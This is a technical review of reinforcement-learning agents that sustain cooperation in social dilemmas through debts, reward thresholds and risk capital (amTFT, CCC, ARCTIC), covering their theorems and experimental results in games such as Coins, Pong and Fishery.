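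This agent retaliates against any departure from its model of cooperation, and cooperative policies differ between training runs. When no coin is on the board, a player's moves hardly matter, so training does little to make the networks choose the same ones. If a partner's moves match the agent's model 95 percent of the time, the chance of 50 steps without a mismatch is about 8 percent, and a game of Coins lasts hundreds of steps.

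An amTFT agent avoids most of this because it measures how serious each mismatch is and punishes for a limited time. The comparison with grim trigger is therefore the paper's best evidence that measuring the seriousness of a defection is worthwhile.

The collapse is clear in the Pong scores. In the summary table, grim trigger's incentive to cooperate is −18, meaning that a partner did 18 points worse by cooperating with it than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer later measured −18.4 for an agent that always defects, so on this measure grim trigger had become a defector.

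### Pong, where the tables disagree

The amTFT results in Pong are harder to interpret because two tables in the same paper are inconsistent. The summary table lists amTFT's safety as −1 and its incentive to cooperate as 2.5, but the values calculated from the full tournament table, which lists the average score for every pairing, are −4 and 0. Grim trigger's incentive to cooperate also differs, at −18 in the summary table and −15 when calculated from the tournament table.

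The captions for Coins and Pong are also mistakenly swapped in the full table. The rules of the games are enough to tell which results belong to which game. Every goal in the Pong Player's Dilemma takes 1 point from the pair's joint total, so two players can never both finish above zero, whereas two cooperators in Coins earn dozens of points each. Correcting the captions doesn't resolve the other disagreement.

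The incentive is the most important figure. If it is 2.5, a partner does slightly better by cooperating with amTFT than by defecting. If it is 0, the partner has no reason to prefer cooperating over defecting, so amTFT does not reward cooperation in Pong, although it still removes the large reward for defecting against a pure cooperator.

The later tournament by Peysakhovich and Lerer helps here, because they built amTFT agents from the same 18 pairs of trained policies and ran the games afresh:

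| amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, summary table | −1 | 2.5 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, from the full table | −4 | 0 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, later tournament | −5.2 | 2.6 |

The new incentive score agrees with the summary table and the new safety score agrees with the full table, so neither original table is entirely right. Most likely, amTFT rewards cooperation in Pong by a small margin and is less safe than the summary suggests. The same researchers produced the new scores using the same networks, so this is not an independent replication. Their table also gives no error margins.

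The margin of 2.6 points looks larger when compared with the result of defecting against a pure cooperator. In the later tournament, two cooperators finished on 0 each, while a defector playing a cooperator earned about 12 points and left the cooperator on about −24. Defecting against amTFT led to a loss of 2.6 points instead of a gain of 12. The amTFT agent finished on about −11 against a defector. It lost less than half as much as the cooperator did, but nearly twice as much as a player who defected throughout, who finished on −5.9.

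Two amTFT agents also cooperated less well with each other than they had in Coins. They finished with −1.6 points each, about 73 percent of the way from mutual defection to perfect cooperation, compared with 92 percent in Coins. Each goal lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point, so they scored about three goals per game even though both set out to cooperate.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a risky version of the game, in which conceding a goal costs 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The expected cost is still 2, so in principle a rule based on expected rewards should behave as before. The incentive was almost unchanged at 2.5, and safety was −3.1. But two amTFT agents now scored −3.6 each, much closer to the −5.8 that two defectors earned.

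Noise in the simulations may explain part of that drop. The number of points lost to one conceded goal now has a standard deviation of 6, while the agent is trying to detect a gain of 1 point. If each simulated game contained one such goal, the agent would need about 144 games to reduce the typical error in the average to half a point. The researchers note that rollouts need large batches in this version.

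### Teaching a selfish learner

Every partner in the tournament had finished learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich also asked what a partner would learn if it trained from scratch against amTFT. This is a harder test than the incentive measure because a learner can search for any policy that increases its reward, including ones that exploit the threshold or the punishment rule.

A selfish learner trained in Coins against three fixed partners. It learned to exploit a pure cooperator by taking coins of both colours, and it did the same against a pure defector. Against amTFT it learned to cooperate, collecting only its own coins. The learner maximised only its own reward in all three cases, so the difference in its behaviour came from the partner's rule.

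This result contrasts sharply with the same paper's experiment on two memory-equipped learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which settled into defection unless defecting had no advantage. Each of those learners faced a partner that was also changing and had not yet developed punishments. The amTFT agent punishes from the first game and keeps applying the same rule for as long as the learner needs to discover the consequences of stealing.

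Later work on a smaller version of Coins suggests a possible objection. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) found that a skilled fixed player can pick up every coin before a beginner reaches it, which leaves the beginner with nothing to learn from. Such a beginner would steal few coins and might be mistaken for a cooperator. When each player was shown the board centred on its own position, new learners collected about as many coins as their skilled opponents. The teacher experiment includes a check against this problem, because the learner facing a pure defector did learn to grab coins, even though a pure defector leaves fewer coins for a beginner than amTFT does.

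Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat the experiment in Pong because training was unstable at the discounting it needed. A rough calculation from the later tournament's scores indicates why ordinary discounting would not have worked. Two defectors score about 12 goals between them in a game. If a game lasts 1,000 steps, as in Peysakhovich and Lerer's risky version, that is about one goal every 80 steps, and a player loses half a point per goal on average. The Pong agents had trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a point 80 steps away worth about 0.45 now. Even if amTFT punished a goal by defecting forever, the learner's total discounted loss would be only about 0.4 points, less than the 1 point it had just gained.

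Permanent punishment would outweigh that gain only if the discount factor exceeded about 0.995. A discount factor that high makes learning harder, because the network has to predict rewards over many hundreds of steps, despite the chance events in between. The theorem's patience requirement is therefore also a practical limit, because a punishment can deter a learner only if training lets it connect the punishment with the theft.

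Agents can also learn to reciprocate instead of having a designer build it in. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), one agent in Coins, the imitator, learns to match its partner's number of recent defections. As the imitator came to mirror the partner's choice of coins, the partner increasingly left the wrong coins alone. The defection count serves the same purpose as amTFT's debit, but it treats every stolen coin equally and doesn't require a Q-function. This works in Coins, where every theft is worth the same amount, but would work less well in games where some defections are worse than others.

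*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) trains agents that take into account how their own behaviour will change what their partner learns next, without keeping any explicit record of wrongs. On a 3×3 board, these agents learned to cooperate with each other. Against a program that always took the shortest path to any coin, they defected and scored close to 0, the best possible result. They did nearly as well when they had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour. Hand-built debts are therefore one of several ways to produce reciprocity in Coins.

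### Learned Q-functions and the cost of rollouts

A trained network can predict the two Q-values in the debit almost instantly, but Lerer and Peysakhovich found learned Q-functions hard to use, for two reasons.

One problem is that bias accumulates. An agent that uses a Q-function to choose its next move only needs to rank the options correctly, and a small error rarely changes the ranking. An amTFT agent, however, adds the errors up. If the network overrates the partner's usual way of moving by just 0.01 points per step, then after 500 steps a partner who has stolen nothing has a debt of 5 points, as much as if they had stolen five coins. Random errors partly cancel out. If each error is 0.1 points but equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum after 500 steps is typically about 2.2 points.

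The other reason is that the training data contain too few examples of the actions whose values matter most. In cooperative self-play, Red almost never steps onto a blue coin, so the network has to estimate the value of doing so from situations that only resemble it. Better training of the cooperative policy makes this worse, because a policy that never takes blue coins produces no examples of this.

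A designer can supply the missing examples by training the Q-function separately, with the two cooperative policies frozen. In each practice game, one player makes an occasional random move and then goes back to cooperating, and the network learns to predict the reward that player collects from that move onward. The debit calculation requires this quantity, the reward from one departure followed by cooperation. This training adds thefts to the data, but it does not guarantee that the remaining errors will cancel.

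Sufficiently long rollouts avoid the network's bias but take far more computing time. With 32 pairs of 20-step simulated games, an agent simulates 1,280 steps to evaluate a single move. Peysakhovich and Lerer's later agent also simulates 64 games, but it advances each by only one step per step of the real game, so it simulates a twentieth as many steps.

As Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the rule, amTFT needs an estimate only when the partner's action differs from the one its cooperative policy suggests, which saves some of that computation. Rollouts in Pong still take a lot of computation, because the simulator has to draw every frame, both networks have to process it, and 20 steps would usually be too few for anybody to score. Rollouts also need a simulator, which video games come with but most real situations lack.

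### Whether Coins tests memory

Coins became a standard test for agents in social dilemmas, partly because Lerer and Peysakhovich had argued that players who see only the current board cannot sustain cooperation in it. Later researchers changed the rules. Many use a 3×3 grid with one red and one blue coin, each of which reappears elsewhere as soon as a player collects it. Zhou and colleagues reduced the loss a player takes when the other collects their coin from 2 points to 1. Stastny and colleagues, who adapted amTFT, kept the loss at 2. They treated a score of 0 points each, which results when both players collect every coin they can, as failed cooperation.

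Khan and colleagues found a flaw in the small version while studying opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to steer what its partner learns. They compared Shaper, an agent with memory, with a simpler agent that sees only the present board. Against naive learners, the simpler agent earned 5.44 points per episode and Shaper earned 4.63, even though being unable to remember who stole what should have put the simpler agent at a disadvantage.

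The explanation is that some recent defections can be inferred from the current board, so an agent can respond to them without memory. If both players and a coin are on one square, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, and its replacement has landed on top of them. One of the players must then have been going for a coin that wasn't its own. The only other way to reach that position is for both players and the coin to start on one square, which happens in about 0.1 percent of games.

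This undermines Coins as a test of memory, but it weakens the amTFT results much less. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, no coin is left on the board after somebody takes one, so the clue that Khan and colleagues identified is missing. Their memoryless agent also did not sustain mutual cooperation. Its partners finished on −4.17, which means it had learned to exploit them.

The criticism applies more to later methods that researchers have tested only in the small version, where a high score is weak evidence that an agent keeps track of its partner's behavior. Khan and colleagues went on to test larger games in which players see only part of the map and carry what they have collected. When the underlying game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper scored 22.44 points and the memoryless agent scored 16.16.

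*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) still uses the small version, with 16-step episodes in which the last step gives no reward. The original game averaged 500 steps in training, long enough for a partner to build up a debt, be punished and return to cooperation several times. Fifteen rewarded steps leave little room for that, so an agent's score in the short game is weak evidence of how it would manage a long-running debt.

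## Judging a partner by one's own rewards when its actions are hidden

An amTFT agent cannot compute a debit for a move it doesn't see, and partners' moves are often hidden. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) for such cases. A CCC agent tracks its own rewards instead of its partner's actions. It cooperates as long as its total reward is roughly what it would expect with a cooperative partner, and defects otherwise.

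A shortfall in the agent's income works loosely like a debt, because the agent withholds cooperation until its income recovers. However, a shortfall caused by bad luck counts against the partner just as much as one caused by theft.

### The threshold

The agent keeps one number, its average reward per step so far, and compares it with a threshold:

T = (1 − α) ρ_CC + α ρ_CD

Here ρ_CC is the average reward per step that the agent would earn in the long run if both players cooperated, and ρ_CD is what it would earn by cooperating with a defector. The slack α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is (it is unrelated to the α in amTFT). The agent follows its cooperative policy while its average reward is above T and its defecting policy otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so an α of 0.05 puts T at 2.85.

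In a larger game, the agent has to estimate the threshold from its trained policies, which come from the same two rounds of self-play as amTFT's. It simulates one batch of games between two cooperators and another in which it cooperates with a defector, and keeps a running total of its own reward in each game. The threshold at each time step is a weighted average of a low percentile of the totals from the first batch, with weight 1 − α, and the mean of the totals from the second, with weight α. The low percentile allows for chance, an unlucky starting position, and a partner whose training produced a slightly different way of cooperating.

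The agent doesn't need its partner's rewards during play, although training the cooperative policy still uses both players' rewards. Its simulations also take much less computation than amTFT's. A designer could compute the thresholds once, for the longest game of interest, and reuse them, so the agent would make only one comparison per step.

### When bad luck looks like defection

Suppose an agent earns either 1 point or nothing in each round. Its probability of earning the point is 0.8 with a cooperative partner and 0.5 with a defector. It sets its threshold halfway between, at 0.65 points per round.

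After ten rounds the agent has 6 points. Its average of 0.6 is below the threshold, so it concludes that the partner is defecting. But a cooperative partner would leave it with 6 points or fewer about one time in eight. A longer record makes both kinds of mistake rarer:

| Rounds | Cooperator falls below the threshold | Defector stays above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 17% |
| 30 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
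| 100 | 0.03% | 0.09% |

The gap between the two partners' expected totals grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the typical effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. After ten rounds, the expected totals are 3 points apart and chance typically moves a total by about 1.5. After a hundred rounds, they are 30 points apart and chance typically moves a total by 4 or 5.

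A CCC agent makes this comparison at every step, not just after the hundredth round, so the record may still be very short. The percentile rule helps in these early rounds. With the tenth percentile and an α of 0.05, the threshold after ten rounds would be 5.95 points in total, so an agent with 6 points would go on cooperating. But a defector would also have a 38 percent chance of passing at that stage.

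### What the theorem guarantees

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, under the rule with a fixed T, both players' average rewards converge to those of mutual cooperation if the partner always follows its cooperative policy. Early bad luck may push the agent's average below T, but T is lower than ρ_CC, so a partner that keeps cooperating eventually raises it above T again. The agent's surplus over T then grows until a run of bad luck is unlikely to erase it. They also prove that if the partner's behavior leaves the agent averaging less than T in the long run, the agent eventually defects permanently, and the partner can average no more than it would get from mutual defection.

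The proof requires reward ergodicity, which means that each pair of policies has a long-run average reward that doesn't depend on where the game started. A fishing game in which players can permanently empty the lake would violate this, because an early accident would lower the agent's average reward however well the partner behaved afterwards. The players must also care only about undiscounted long-run averages. As with amTFT, cooperative policies must be interchangeable. The two defecting policies must form a Nash equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperation.

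Peysakhovich and Lerer also assume that an agent that switches between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator earns at least as much as one that always cooperates. Otherwise, the agent's own punishments could keep its income below the threshold. In their example, an agent cooperates by walking to the left side of a room and defects by walking to the right, so one that keeps switching stays in the middle and earns nothing. They address this by setting a lower threshold for starting to defect than for returning to cooperation, so that the agent cooperates or defects for longer before switching.

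Even where all this holds, a partner can exploit the gap between the threshold and the payoff from steady cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T at 2.85, a partner can defect in just under one round in twenty without ever being punished, and averages about 3.1 points per round instead of 3. It can also defect many times in a row after a long period of cooperation. After 1,000 cooperative rounds, the agent has 150 points more than the threshold requires, so the partner can defect 53 times in a row before the agent responds. The allowance in CCC grows with every round, whereas the threshold in amTFT caps what a partner can gain over the whole game.

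Too much slack removes the deterrent. With α at 0.9, T is 0.3, which is less than the 1 point per round that each agent gets from mutual defection. When the agent retaliates against a constant defector, its own average rises above T and it goes back to cooperating. It cooperates in about 70 percent of rounds, and the defector averages 3.8 points. The theorem allows any α between 0 and 1, but it does not cover this defector, because the victim's average is T rather than below it. To deter this defector, the designer has to keep T above the mutual-defection payoff, which here means an α below 2/3.

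A partner can end a punishment by cooperating while being punished, and can shorten it by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". amTFT's punishments end on their own. This difference could matter when two CCC agents meet. If both agents' average rewards fall below their thresholds, both defect, and neither average recovers because mutual defection yields less than T. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because its first part assumes a partner that cooperates unconditionally.

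### Fishery and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game called Fishery to test the agent when it cannot see its partner. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each confined to a 5×5 grid that the other cannot see. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so an agent that catches a young fish gains 1 point and deprives its partner of 3. The partner sees only that fewer mature fish arrive, which also happens by chance.

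The researchers trained 50 pairs of selfish and cooperative policies for 40,000 games. They used a plain policy-gradient method because methods that estimate the value of each state failed to learn cooperation. An agent that has just eaten a young fish sees the same empty water as one that has let the fish swim across, although the second situation is worth more to the pair.

In 22 match-ups against pure cooperators and pure defectors, CCC agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and began defecting against the defectors quickly enough to avoid being fully exploited. A tournament of 1,000-step games drew policies at random from the trained pool, so that agents met partners they had not trained with. In these games, CCC agents did well against each other, and their partners earned more by cooperating than by defecting.

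Pong allows a direct comparison with amTFT because both players see everything and the researchers built both kinds of agent from the same trained policies. In the risky version of the game, a player who concedes a goal usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 20 points.

| | Earns with its own kind | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, ordinary game | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT, ordinary game | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
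| CCC, risky game | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT, risky game | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, the agent that needs less computation does at least as well on all three measures. The two CCC agents also avoided permanent mutual defection and finished with a score of 0, the best possible joint result.

CCC fails as a deterrent in the risky game, where a partner earns 5.7 points more by defecting against it than by cooperating. In a game of Pong, a defector scores about 12 goals against a pure cooperator. Each goal has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss, so the cooperator would lose nothing in about 28 percent of games, and the first six goals are more likely than not to cause no loss. An agent that judges by its income has no reason to retaliate until it suffers a loss, and by then much of the game is over. An amTFT agent can respond to the attacking play itself because it works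 with expected losses and gains. Still, two CCC agents lost far less to each other in the risky game than two amTFT agents did.

### Outcomes and intentions

Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this limit and illustrate it with an experiment that Fiery Cushman and colleagues ran with human subjects in 2009. A player with money to divide chooses which of two dice will decide the split. The fair die usually produces an even split and occasionally an unfair one, while the unfair die seldom produces an even split. An agent that looks only at outcomes condemns a player who chose the fair die but rolled an unfair split, and approves of one who chose the unfair die but rolled an even split. An agent like amTFT would compare the dice. The human subjects relied heavily on the outcome of the throw, more than an optimal rule would.

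If the same two players repeated the game many times, the average split would reveal which die the first player tended to choose. But more data can't distinguish the effect of a partner's actions from that of a lasting change in the environment. If the number of fish in the lake halves for good, the agent's income falls as it would if its partner on the far shore were stealing, and a CCC agent will punish an innocent partner. A lasting increase in fish can hide theft. For a hidden condition that scales both players' rewards equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' rewards, but this requires the agent to see its partner's rewards.

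They also say that CCC gives no general protection against a partner that wants to destroy value and doesn't mind reducing its own rewards, because the threat of lower rewards doesn't deter it. They conclude that agents will need to combine evidence about outcomes with evidence about intentions.

### Review strategies

Economists studied the same problem in contracts between a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, such as an employee, whose effort the principal can't observe. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) proposed that the principal pay a fixed wage for a period, then review the results as a whole. Peysakhovich and Lerer don't cite that paper, but their rule follows much the same logic.

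In the simplest version, each round ends in success or failure, and the agent's effort sets the probability of success. Let â be that probability when the agent works as hard as the two would ideally agree on. The principal pays the same wage for R rounds whatever happens, and counts the successes. The agent passes if the count is at least

Râ − B

where B is a margin for bad luck. If the agent passes, a new review period begins with a clean slate. If it fails, both sides spend M rounds behaving as they would in a one-off deal, with worse terms and less effort, and then start again.

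The margin B has to be wide enough to protect an honest agent from bad luck and narrow enough to catch a lazy one. Radner makes B proportional to R raised to some power between 1/2 and 1. Chance variation in the count grows only with the square root of R, so the margin eventually outgrows it, while shrinking as a share of the total. If â = 0.8 and B = 0.5 × R^0.75, the margin for a review of 100 rounds is about 16 successes. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random total is to stray far from its mean, puts an honest agent's chance of failing that review at no more than 6.4 percent. For 10,000 rounds, the margin is 500 successes, or 5 percent of the rounds, and the honest agent's chance of failing is at most 0.64 percent.

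Longer reviews delay punishment, so they deter only patient agents. Radner proves that if both players are patient enough, some equilibrium gives each of them nearly the payoff of the ideal arrangement. The principal also needs a reason to keep paying, so the agent responds to a missed wage with a period of minimal effort. Neither player relies on a binding commitment, whereas the theorem for amTFT assumes an agent committed to its rule.

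Because the record is cleared after each review, a partner can't build up years of good results and then use them to offset a long run of defections, as it can with CCC. But within each period, an agent that meets its quota early can coast until the review, and one that has fallen too far behind to catch up has little reason to keep trying. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of any successes beyond the quota, and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short. The second suggestion resembles amTFT, which matches the punishment to the size of the debt.

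In an appendix, Radner extends the argument to a principal who judges the agent directly by the principal's own payoffs, as a CCC agent does. *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games* (Cho, 1995) comes even closer to the CCC rule. Its strategies reduce the whole history to a linear function of past outcomes and use a single threshold to determine each action. Without discounting, such strategies can sustain nearly all the payoffs the folk theorem allows.

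These results have limits that matter for learning agents. Radner assumes that luck is independent from one round to the next, and notes that his analysis would generally fail if the agent observed a condition at the start that kept affecting payoffs. He also cites a partnership game in which players who discount the future stay a fixed distance from the ideal outcome, however patient they are, although players who don't discount can reach it. CCC's guarantee covers only players who don't discount. Saving up evidence for a review may also bring little benefit over responding to each signal as it arrives. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that, as players become more patient, the losses from the two approaches shrink at the same rate under certain conditions on what the signals reveal.

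### Hidden gifts

A CCC agent can at least observe its own rewards during the game. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), Malenfant and Richards study help that the recipient can't detect when it is given, such as a neighbour leaving a parking space free for someone who never learns of it.

The game has two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both earn another point once both doors are open, so the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the 3×3 patch of squares around it. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet, so it has no partner action to record in an account of debts.

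Malenfant and Richards trained nine kinds of learning agent, several of them built for cooperative tasks, for 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Telling the agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When the researchers also showed each agent its own last action, plain policy-gradient learners succeeded far more often than chance, though erratically, while three more elaborate methods still failed. A correction to the learning rule, computed from the agent's own policy, later made the plain policy-gradient learners succeed more consistently.

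The successful learners needed a better memory of their own gifts, not of their partner's. Debts address a different problem, because this game isn't a social dilemma. An agent that has opened its door loses nothing by dropping the key, so no punishment is needed to outweigh a temptation to keep it.

An agent that opens its door and receives the shared point in the same step can infer from its rewards that its partner used the key first and left it. The episode ends then, however, so an agent that judges its partner by its own rewards could only take the help into account in later episodes. An agent that withheld the key to punish past neglect would also lose its own share of the joint reward. Malenfant and Richards suggest that agents in such settings may need to predict what others will do, since they can't easily tell whether the help will continue.

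### Seeing the actions but not the rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) addresses the reverse case, in which agents see others' actions but not their rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then uses what it learned to estimate another agent's rewards from that agent's situation and actions, much as the agent of Morri and colleagues puts itself in its partner's position. The method therefore helps with amTFT's need to know its partner's rewards, but it does not help an agent that cannot see its partner.

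One experiment adds a "standing ledger" that records every agent's predicted returns across episodes. In the game Escape Room, some agents must lose 1 point each to pull a lever so that others can leave and collect 10. When agents learned to escape without the ledger, the same ones pulled the lever every time. The ledger reduces the reward of an agent that has been ahead. Agents trained with it shared the losses more evenly, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total. The agents had no way to tell whose turn it was to pull the lever. The ledger is closer to a record of inequality than of debt, since an agent can be ahead without taking anything from another agent.

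When each agent could see only part of the map, its reward predictions stayed accurate, but agents that disliked inequality also relied on a forecast of how well others were placed to earn in future. With only part of another agent's surroundings in view, that forecast was wrong. The agents reacted to inequalities that didn't exist, and their cooperation collapsed. Mohamed and colleagues partly restored it by removing the forecast and having agents judge others only by what they had already earned.

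## Limiting losses to what past cooperation has earned

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat records what a partner has taken. Roman and colleagues' agent, ARCTIC (Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation), instead adds up how much better it has done with its partner than it could have guaranteed itself alone. This total is its risk capital, and it risks roughly that much on further cooperation.

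### A limit on the total loss

The guarantee starts from the minimax value, v, which is the highest average payoff a player can secure whatever the partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Roman and colleagues used, mutual cooperation pays 3/4 each and mutual defection 1/4 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Constant defection secures 1/4 and nothing secures more, so v = 1/4. A strategy σ is ε-safe if

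E[u(σ, τ)] ≥ v − ε for every partner strategy τ

where u is the agent's payoff. With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a player 1/4 and gives the partner 3/4, whatever the partner does. An agent that cooperates with probability α therefore risks α/4, and a single round is ε-safe if α is at most 4ε. Complete safety (ε = 0) rules out cooperating at all.

The idea of letting ε rise and fall comes from competitive games. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, wanted a program to exploit its model of an opponent without heavy losses if the model was wrong. Their program chooses only among ε-safe strategies and updates its allowance after every round:

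ε(t + 1) = ε(t) + f(t + 1) + u(t) − v

Here u(t) is the expected payoff of the program's strategy against the opponent's actual move, and f is a small top-up that shrinks over time. The program can never lose more in a round than its current allowance, so its total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of the top-ups. In rock-paper-scissors, the chosen f limits this loss to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. Of 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, 15 scored significantly higher with the method added, and none scored significantly lower.

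Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that a program does not need the top-ups and can risk only what its opponent has given away. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes these "gifts" as moves that are not a best reply to some equilibrium strategy. A gift is a mistake in a competitive game, but a partner who cooperates in a social dilemma gives the agent something without making a mistake. ARCTIC treats what the partner gives as capital.

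*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the guarantee for repeated two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The argument also applies to social dilemmas because the accounting uses only the agent's own payoffs. If the agent never risks more than its balance, the balance never falls below zero, and the agent's total expected loss relative to v cannot exceed its starting capital.

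### How a small stake grows

Any act of cooperation can meet with defection, so an agent has to give up some safety to cooperate first. Roman and colleagues argue that this trade-off becomes mild in a long game because the agent can reinvest its returns.

Suppose the partner defects in the first round, then cooperates in each later round with the probability the agent used in the previous one. The agent starts with 0.01 of capital, enough to cooperate with probability 0.04, and uses it all in round 1. In round 2 the partner cooperates with probability 0.04, which gains the agent 0.03. The agent risks that in round 3 and has 0.09 by round 5 and 0.27 by round 7, enough to cooperate with certainty. From round 10 both players always cooperate. Over 100 rounds the agent gains about 46 points more than it would from mutual defection, out of a possible 50, and it never risks losing more than 0.01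 overall.

Roman and colleagues derive a limit on how fast this can go. If the partner's response is worth at most d times the agent's previous probability of cooperating, the affordable probability grows by a factor of at most about Φ per round:

Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2, where C = d/(P − S)

Here d is 3/4 and P − S is 1/4, so C is 3 and Φ is about 2.3. Growth in the example is slower, a tripling every two rounds, because the formula leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating. Either way, the delay depends on the logarithm of the starting capital, not on the length of the game. Starting with 0.0001 instead of 0.01 would delay full cooperation by only eight rounds.

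However, the partner in this model can see the probability with which the agent intends to cooperate, while most partners see only what the agent does. If a partner waits for the agent to actually cooperate, the agent cannot tell it from a constant defector until then. Against a constant defector, the agent's probabilities of cooperating in each round can sum to at most 4ε over the game if the agent is to stay within its permitted loss. With 0.01 of capital, cooperation would therefore begin in at most 4 percent of games. The average return would still be large compared with the stake, but most games would end in constant defection. Small stakes grow reliably only if the players can see each other's intentions or the partner is willing to cooperate first.

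### From a balance to a move

ARCTIC chooses its moves by combining two beliefs about its partner. Under the adversarial belief, the partner will do whatever hurts the agent most. Under the cooperation-promoting belief, the partner will cooperate more in future if the agent now cooperates with probability at least x, and less if it doesn't. The agent gives the cooperation-promoting belief a weight of ε and the adversarial belief a weight of 1 − ε, then plays its best reply to the mixture. It then adds that round's u − v to ε, capping ε at 1.

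Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent believes that its choice now decides whether a cooperation-promoting partner will always cooperate or always defect from the next round on. The paper's condition for cooperating is then α/4 ≤ 6.75ε, where the left side is the immediate loss and the right side is the expected future benefit. Cooperating with a probability above x brings no further benefit, so the agent cooperates with probability x or not at all. If x is 1/2, it cooperates with that probability whenever ε is at least 1/54.

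Here are five rounds with x = 1/2 and a starting capital of 0.25, against a partner that always cooperates and one that always defects:

| Round | Chance of cooperating with the cooperator | Balance afterwards | Chance of cooperating with the defector | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
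| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, the agent's own cooperation reduces its balance by 0.125 on average. If its partner is the cooperator, the partner's move then adds 0.75, raising the balance to 0.875. The defector adds nothing, so the agent's capital runs out after two rounds and it defects from then on. Against the defector, its expected total over the five rounds is 1 point, which is 0.25 less than constant defection would have earned and exactly equals the starting capital it lost.

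The agent's expected score with the cooperator is 0.875 points per round. The cooperator's is only 0.375, half of what it would get from mutual cooperation. The agent has no incentive to give more than x, even to a partner that gives everything.

ARCTIC uses one number as both a budget and a degree of belief, so its guarantee does not fully hold. With a balance of 0.05, the agent would still cooperate with probability 1/2 and risk 0.125, more than it has. Roman and colleagues base their safety claim on Ganzfried and Sandholm's results, but those methods directly limit how much the agent can risk in each round. The excess risk is small in this example because the balance can never fall below about −0.11 and the agent defects while the balance is negative. A designer could prevent it by capping the probability of cooperating at four times the balance (4ε).

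By default, ARCTIC starts with no capital and defects until its partner gives it some. Two such agents would defect against each other forever unless one cooperated by accident. In Roman and colleagues' simulations, 5 percent of actions were random, so accidental cooperation could supply the first capital. On average over 200 runs of 100 rounds each, the agent soon cooperated at rate x with tit-for-tat and with a partner that held the cooperation-promoting belief, built up capital more slowly with a copy of itself, and hardly cooperated with a constant defector.

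### What the trained agents did

Roman and colleagues trained the agent's neural network in a game where the stated belief was true, because a network trained by trial and error does not compute a best reply to a belief. The training partner received the sum of both players' rewards as long as the agent had recently cooperated enough, and only its own reward otherwise. After training, the agent played the ordinary game. The agent's network had a memory layer, but its only input was the current value of ε.

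The researchers compared it with the same learning method without any beliefs (the baseline) and with an agent trained on the cooperation-promoting belief alone. They also ran a Stag Hunt, in which two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors 1/4 each, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the partner who defected gets 3/4. Nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator there, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will. These are the agents' own scores over 100 rounds:

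| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, with a copy | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a defector | Stag Hunt, with a copy | Stag Hunt, against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Cooperation-promoting belief only | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 0 | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

Constant mutual defection earns 25 points in either game, and full cooperation earns 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt. Raising the starting capital from 0 to 1 lowered ARCTIC's score against a defector by at most a quarter of a point. It raised ARCTIC's score with a copy of itself by 11 points in one game and 46 in the other, which is the paper's best evidence that accepting a small risk can greatly increase cooperation.

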